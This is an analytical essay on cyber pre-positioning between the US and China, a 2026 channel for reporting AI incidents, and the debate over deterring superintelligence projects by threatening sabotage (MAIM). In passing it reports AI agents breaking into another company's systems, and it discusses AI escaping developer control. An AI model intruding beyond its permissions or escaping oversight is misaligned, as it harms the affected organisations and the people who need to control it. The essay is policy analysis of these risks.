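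### Preparing the same in return

In April 2024 Lorna Mahlock, commander of the American military's Cyber National Mission Force, said she expected other hackers to copy Volt Typhoon (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says*). The victim might copy it too, to be able to retaliate or to have something to bargain with.

The United States may have gained similar hidden access to Russia's infrastructure. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed disruptive software in Russia's electricity grid, partly as a warning after Russian intrusions into American infrastructure. President Trump said the story was untrue.

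It is much less clear whether Volt Typhoon led to anything similar against China. The accusations from Harbin would be an example if they were true and the American operation was a response to Volt Typhoon. But documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been breaking into Chinese networks long before Volt Typhoon became public, so each government can describe its own intrusions as a response to the other's.

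Western governments have taken a greater interest in cyber deterrence. *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives long-term pre-positioning as one of the reasons. It lists measures including policies, exercises, sanctions, operations and public attribution. Only some of these involve entering a rival's systems, and governments rarely disclose when they have done so.

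### Could mutual access keep both sides careful?

Hidden access might instead make war less likely. If each government could disrupt the other's electricity and transport, neither could start a conflict without expecting serious damage at home. The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage depends on similar reasoning.

The lack of a large disruption since 2023 is consistent with this view. So are the reported remarks in Geneva, since access can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. But a simpler explanation for the lack of disruption is that the two countries have not yet had a major crisis, which is what China wanted the access for, according to the American agencies.

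Hidden access is also less suited to deterrence than nuclear weapons. A government can display its missiles without losing them, but describing its hidden access in convincing detail would help the rival find and remove it. A vague hint avoids that problem, but the rival may not believe it, or may think it has already removed the intruder. The two sides could then disagree about how much damage each could do, which is dangerous in a crisis.

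Even successful deterrence would not necessarily keep the peace. If fear of blackouts at home kept the United States from defending Taiwan, China might be more willing to attack the island.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the discussion. Concerns at the time included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

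*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing the agreement in nearly identical terms. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, super intelligence. China's State Council called them "AI incidents". Neither government defined an incident. Both also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November.

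In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other online systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had recently done to the AI company Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

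Such a channel could prevent some misunderstandings. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power network by accident, the American government could explain before China treated the intrusion as preparation for war, though China would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel would help much less with deliberate pre-positioning, because a government that had worked hard to hide its access would not report it.

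On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

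Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the American government had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying more broadly that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

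Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has publicly reported sending an alert through the new channel.

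## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

A state that has hidden access to a rival's networks, or missiles that can reach its data centres, can threaten to use them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, proposes a deterrence policy based on such threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

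"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a deterrence policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the response. Under MAIM, a government would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

### How the threat would work

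Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. In their example, Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project while they still could.

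Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A state would start with espionage to find out whether a rival's project was dangerous. If it was, the state could move up an escalation ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, kinetic attacks and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether anything harsher is necessary.

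The main red line, the point at which sabotage would begin, is an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja use this term for AI research done without human researchers, in which many AI systems design their own successors. They consider it the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and a likely way for the developer to lose control of its AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose measures to make the arrangement safer. Governments would discuss their red lines and explain how they would respond if a rival crossed one. Developers would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals would accept inspections and other checks, and avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance.

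### Vulnerable whether or not anyone agrees to it

Rejecting Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a policy would not protect a government's data centres from sabotage by a rival. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, so no government needs to adopt a new doctrine first. If American leaders became convinced that China was months away from a superintelligence that could neutralise American nuclear weapons, they would surely consider sabotage. Chinese leaders would do the same if the positions were reversed.

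If this is right, many objections to MAIM are really objections to an AI race. Misread intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war even if *Superintelligence Strategy* had never been published. Discussing red lines in advance might then prevent a war that would otherwise begin in confusion. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a treaty limiting AI would need some means of stopping a country from cheating, and that governments will not build verification systems until they have a strong reason to, which mutual vulnerability could give them.

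This is the best argument for MAIM, and the 2026 attacks on data centres support part of it, since they confirmed that drones can close a large site. But Yandex's recovery, and the evidence on spare capacity and copied weights, suggest that a country's AI development is much less vulnerable than any one data centre. MAIM could work without a way to stop a rival's AI development permanently, because a long delay might bring the rival to negotiate, but the delay would have to last more than a few weeks.

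The vulnerability may also shrink as developers spread their work over more sites. A defender of MAIM, replying to critics online, said that states should then work to preserve the vulnerability, for example by agreeing to keep their computing centralised. So MAIM describes an existing vulnerability and also recommends preserving it.

Delaney infers from that recommendation that a government that favours MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity at its AI developers, so that rivals could see what they were doing and sabotage them without bombs. It would be odd to ask a company to accept weaker security. A network that Chinese spies can enter may also be open to criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

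### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. The last column of the table gives replies from MAIM's defenders, mainly Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack | Progress in AI comes in small steps | An intelligence recursion is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
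| Visible danger | States can see missiles coming in time to react | Rivals may hide their work, or others may misjudge it | A recursion would take months, and spies could detect it |
| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to strike | AI could disguise who launched an attack | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who would carry it out |
| Surviving forces | The victim can still strike back | AI attacks might break the victim's defences | MAIM relies on acting before a rival succeeds, not on striking back |
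| Reliable effect | Retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move | Sabotage can slow a rival without stopping it |
| Control of the weapon | Missiles do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its developer | That danger is another reason to deter reckless projects |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how deterrence works | Few governments think in terms of MAIM | MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

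The objections about a known attacker and surviving forces only partly apply to MAIM, because Wildeford and Delaney discuss attacks by AI systems, while MAIM involves attacks on AI projects. A missile strike on a data centre would also be easy to trace.

Still, Hendrycks and Khoja are too quick to say that MAIM works without attribution. They want the early steps of the escalation ladder to show a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival's engineers mistake covert sabotage for a hardware fault, the rival gets no warning. If they recognise the sabotage but don't know who did it, their government cannot tell whose demands to discuss and may retaliate against the wrong country.

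Wildeford and Delaney mention a closer nuclear parallel in a footnote. For countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars from having nuclear weapons, building a bomb is itself the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is fairer than the one with MAD but less encouraging, because Iran resumed enrichment after several attacks and inspectors have lost track of its uranium.

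### Where would the red line be?

According to MIRI, an intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it comes so late. By then a rival might need little time to turn its AI into a decisive weapon, so other states would have to detect the recursion quickly and respond almost at once. Developers can also keep improving a model after training it, in ways they fail to predict, and a foreign government would know even less than they do.

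A simple formula shows the difficulty. Suppose AI systems take over a share *a* of research work and do it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

Research is twice as fast at 50% automation, 10 times as fast at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Real research would speed up less, because experiments also need chips. But if progress follows anything like this pattern, the last few percentage points add the most speed, and no single small step, such as from 90% to 91%, looks like a reason to go to war. Strategists call such gradual advances salami slicing.

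Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO territory, who would probably intrude more often if they knew that nobody would shoot.

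This is a good answer to critics who demand a precise threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear threat as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI. If vague threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja say, they also deter saboteurs. The threat has not prevented preparation for sabotage, however, since Volt Typhoon's hackers spent years inside American infrastructure networks.

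Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that proved too short, states could use the same checks to enforce an earlier line. MIRI wants to start with the earlier line and suggests watching advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, which outsiders can observe much more easily than automated research. However, such a limit would also hold back useful AI.

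### What can a rival see?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on information that spies may not be able to get. States can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years.

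Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough might come faster than agencies can interpret the evidence. The work is spread over many companies and sites, so there is more to watch. Spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, and may increase the hostility that MAIM is meant to contain.

A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. In another, they miss a new kind of model and do nothing.

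If recursions are rare, false alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival has started one, and that analysts would detect a real recursion 90% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. The chance of a correct alarm is then 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9), and the chance of a false one is 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), so about two out of three alarms would be false. A second, independent source of evidence would greatly improve the odds that an alarm was correct, but only if the government waited for it.

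Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect inspections and other checks to help. MIRI finds the reasoning circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says states can demand inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but without inspections they may not know which projects are dangerous. To get inspections without knowing this, a state might have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, which would be closer to blackmail than self-defence.

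A government would probably misread some evidence with or without MAIM. But a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects makes a false alarm more harmful, so governments would need a way to check the evidence before adopting one. The US–China channel for AI incidents lets the two governments talk but gives neither the right to inspect anything.

### Can the threat of a delay deter anyone?

An attack on data centres and chip production might delay a country's AI by roughly one to five years, according to the strike model. MIRI doubts that the prospect of such a delay would deter a government that believed its survival depended on superintelligence. In the two war games it describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI in secret. Both programmes slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

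Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let G be the gain from reaching superintelligence first, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the extra loss that a sabotaged state suffers compared with one that stopped voluntarily. Continuing is then worth

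(1 − s) × G − s × C

and stopping is worth nothing. If C is zero, continuing is better whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. If G is 100 and sabotage works 90% of the time, C must be more than 11 to deter the state. If sabotage works only half the time, C must be more than 100.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm would outweigh the gains even if the plan worked. Any attack would to some extent punish the target state, which would lose chips, money and perhaps lives. But the less reliable the sabotage, the more punishment the attacker has to add. MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, with attacks on the wider economy or the armed forces, and considers that much more dangerous.

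Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps going. The state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might also choose slower and safer methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. This reply is plausible, and it weakens Rehman and colleagues' comparison, because a state that avoids a recursion can keep the rest of its AI programme and so gives up much less by stopping than it would by losing everything. The reply depends on rivals being able to tell permitted research from forbidden research.

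### Would an attack start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target could deter the saboteur. If the United States promised massive retaliation for an attack on its data centres, Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments currently regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as far beyond what is acceptable. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that the United States and China have most of their data centres on their own territory, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attackers.

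Rehman and colleagues describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes.

That change has to happen in the country under attack too. An American president whose data centres were burning would be unlikely to accept that China had acted in self-defence, particularly if the United States had not thought it was seeking dominance. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to lead to war, since states already carry them out and often tolerate them. But they are the least likely to cause a long delay, so a state that wanted one would probably have to choose an attack that might start a war.

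Even if China and the United States agreed on MAIM, a third country could still sabotage them. Russia, for example, can't keep up in AI, so it would have little to bargain with, since slowing its own programme would be a small concession. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' AI.

### What Delaney's 25% measures

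Delaney, who wrote the seven-point critique with Wildeford, has also estimated how likely MAIM is to work. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China considers sabotage.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
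| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Delaney's three premises gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay alone is 42% (0.7 × 0.6). The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

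That leaves a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks delay American AI but the United States does not back down. The United States might keep racing from better-protected sites, or strike back. The estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters would most like, in which the threat alone deters the United States and China never has to attack.

The probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. The product would be 15% if each were 10 percentage points lower and 39% if each were 10 points higher.

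Delaney gives reasons for and against each premise. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research, but China might keep enough nuclear weapons to protect itself even from a rival with superintelligent AI. Chinese leaders might find it hard to order an attack that no country has made before, though it would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan. The American public would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but American leaders might think backing down looked weak.

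He also considers whether American promises could remove China's reason to attack. The United States might, for example, build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build AI systems without that safeguard. He doubts that it would accept such strict limits on itself.

Whether MAIM would be desirable is a separate question. Someone who thinks developers will probably lose control of superintelligence unless they slow down might accept some risk of war to get a pause, but someone who considers nuclear war the greater danger would not.

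### How an attempt could escalate

A rival that starts protecting its AI can provoke the attack it fears. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from attacking, including likely retaliation, at 30. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is heading for dominance and a 60% chance that an attack would stop it. Attacking now has an expected net benefit of 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 6.

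If the government can wait a year and learn for certain what the rival is doing, it will attack only if the danger is real. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (0.6 × 100 − 30), or 18, so the government waits. But if the rival is spreading out its chips and burying some of them, an attack next year might have only a 20% chance of working. That attack would not be worth making even if the danger was real, so waiting is worth nothing and attacking now is the better choice.

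Once the rival has finished dispersing, attacking is worth 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 − 30, or −18, so the government does not attack. The dangerous period is therefore while the rival is still dispersing. This follows from MAIM's own logic, but it depends on how much harm the government expects from the rival's dominance. If it rated that harm at 40 instead of 100, attacking would never be worthwhile.

Arnold also describes the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. This spiral is less convincing for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker, but bombing a rival's data centres leaves its missiles and hackers in place, so striking first would not protect the attacker's own AI. The spiral would require one side to believe that superintelligence was so close that even a short delay to the rival would decide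 the race. Progress that fast is possible, but it is among the most disputed assumptions in the debate.

A partial attack would leave the target able to continue its project and with a strong reason to do so, as happened with Iran after the 2021 explosion at its Natanz nuclear site. The attacker would then have to strike again or face a more determined rival. This danger does not depend on any assumption about superintelligence.

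The target might also mistake the purpose of the attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that the Pentagon's networks for cloud computing and for connecting its forces use the same commercial power and servers as industry. If those networks failed during a crisis, American commanders might think China was blinding them before an invasion of Taiwan. Remote data centres would reduce this danger only if governments did their military computing elsewhere. Delaney suggests separating the sites for that reason, though governments increasingly buy the same AI services as everyone else.

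A developer that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary fault for it. If MAIM were in force and a rival were close to a red line, officials would have less time to investigate and more reason to suspect sabotage.

Shared suppliers discourage attacks on the supply chain, since an attacker that hit TSMC or ASML would hurt its own AI companies too. But this makes data centres on the rival's own territory more attractive targets, even though hitting them causes a shorter delay than hitting a supplier and is a direct attack on the rival.

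### *Superpowers and AGI* and the Chinese reaction

In August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by its researcher Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. It covers competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Stokes asks what each government would do while both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do.

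Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the United States to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds first, and to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, is more alarming than the passages the article quotes. Stokes discusses sabotage and cyberattacks before bombing, and writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls a kinetic attack "the final option" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He is rehearsing a decision rather than recommending an attack, though that may not reassure foreign governments.

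The report also casts doubt on a premise of MAIM. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others. It would first have to find uses for the technology that brought it wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and it might not always succeed. AGI is less powerful than superintelligence, so he and Hendrycks could both be right. But if AGI gives a country power only slowly, its rivals would have time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

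Chinese state media reacted angrily. The Global Times commentary *Military strikes on China's data centers?* compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warns that such ideas could become official American policy. It also says the "global digital order" would be at risk if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. The commentary treats data centres as civilian sites that nobody may attack, which is far from the change in attitudes that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. However, a newspaper commentary does not establish what Chinese leaders would do.

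Chinese leaders may not share the belief that drives MAIM either. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence would have no reason to threaten war over it, so American developers would face little deterrence from China even if their data centres were vulnerable.

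### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to make an AI race safer without threats of sabotage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from RAND and Perry World House, collects papers by outside experts on what could make the race unstable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a critic of MAIM, proposes that rivals combine mutual restraint and assurances with greater resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

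Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want to make American AI better able to withstand disruption, so that a rival would achieve less by attacking it and have less reason to try. Defenders of MAIM, by contrast, rely on each side's AI staying open to attack.

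Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would invite panic. The simplified calculation above supports their view of the construction period, when a rival might think it had its last chance to attack, and Frelinger and Mueller's view of the period afterwards. But if both countries' AI could survive an attack, neither could use sabotage to enforce an agreement. They would have to rely on inspections and on penalties such as sanctions or cuts in chip supplies.
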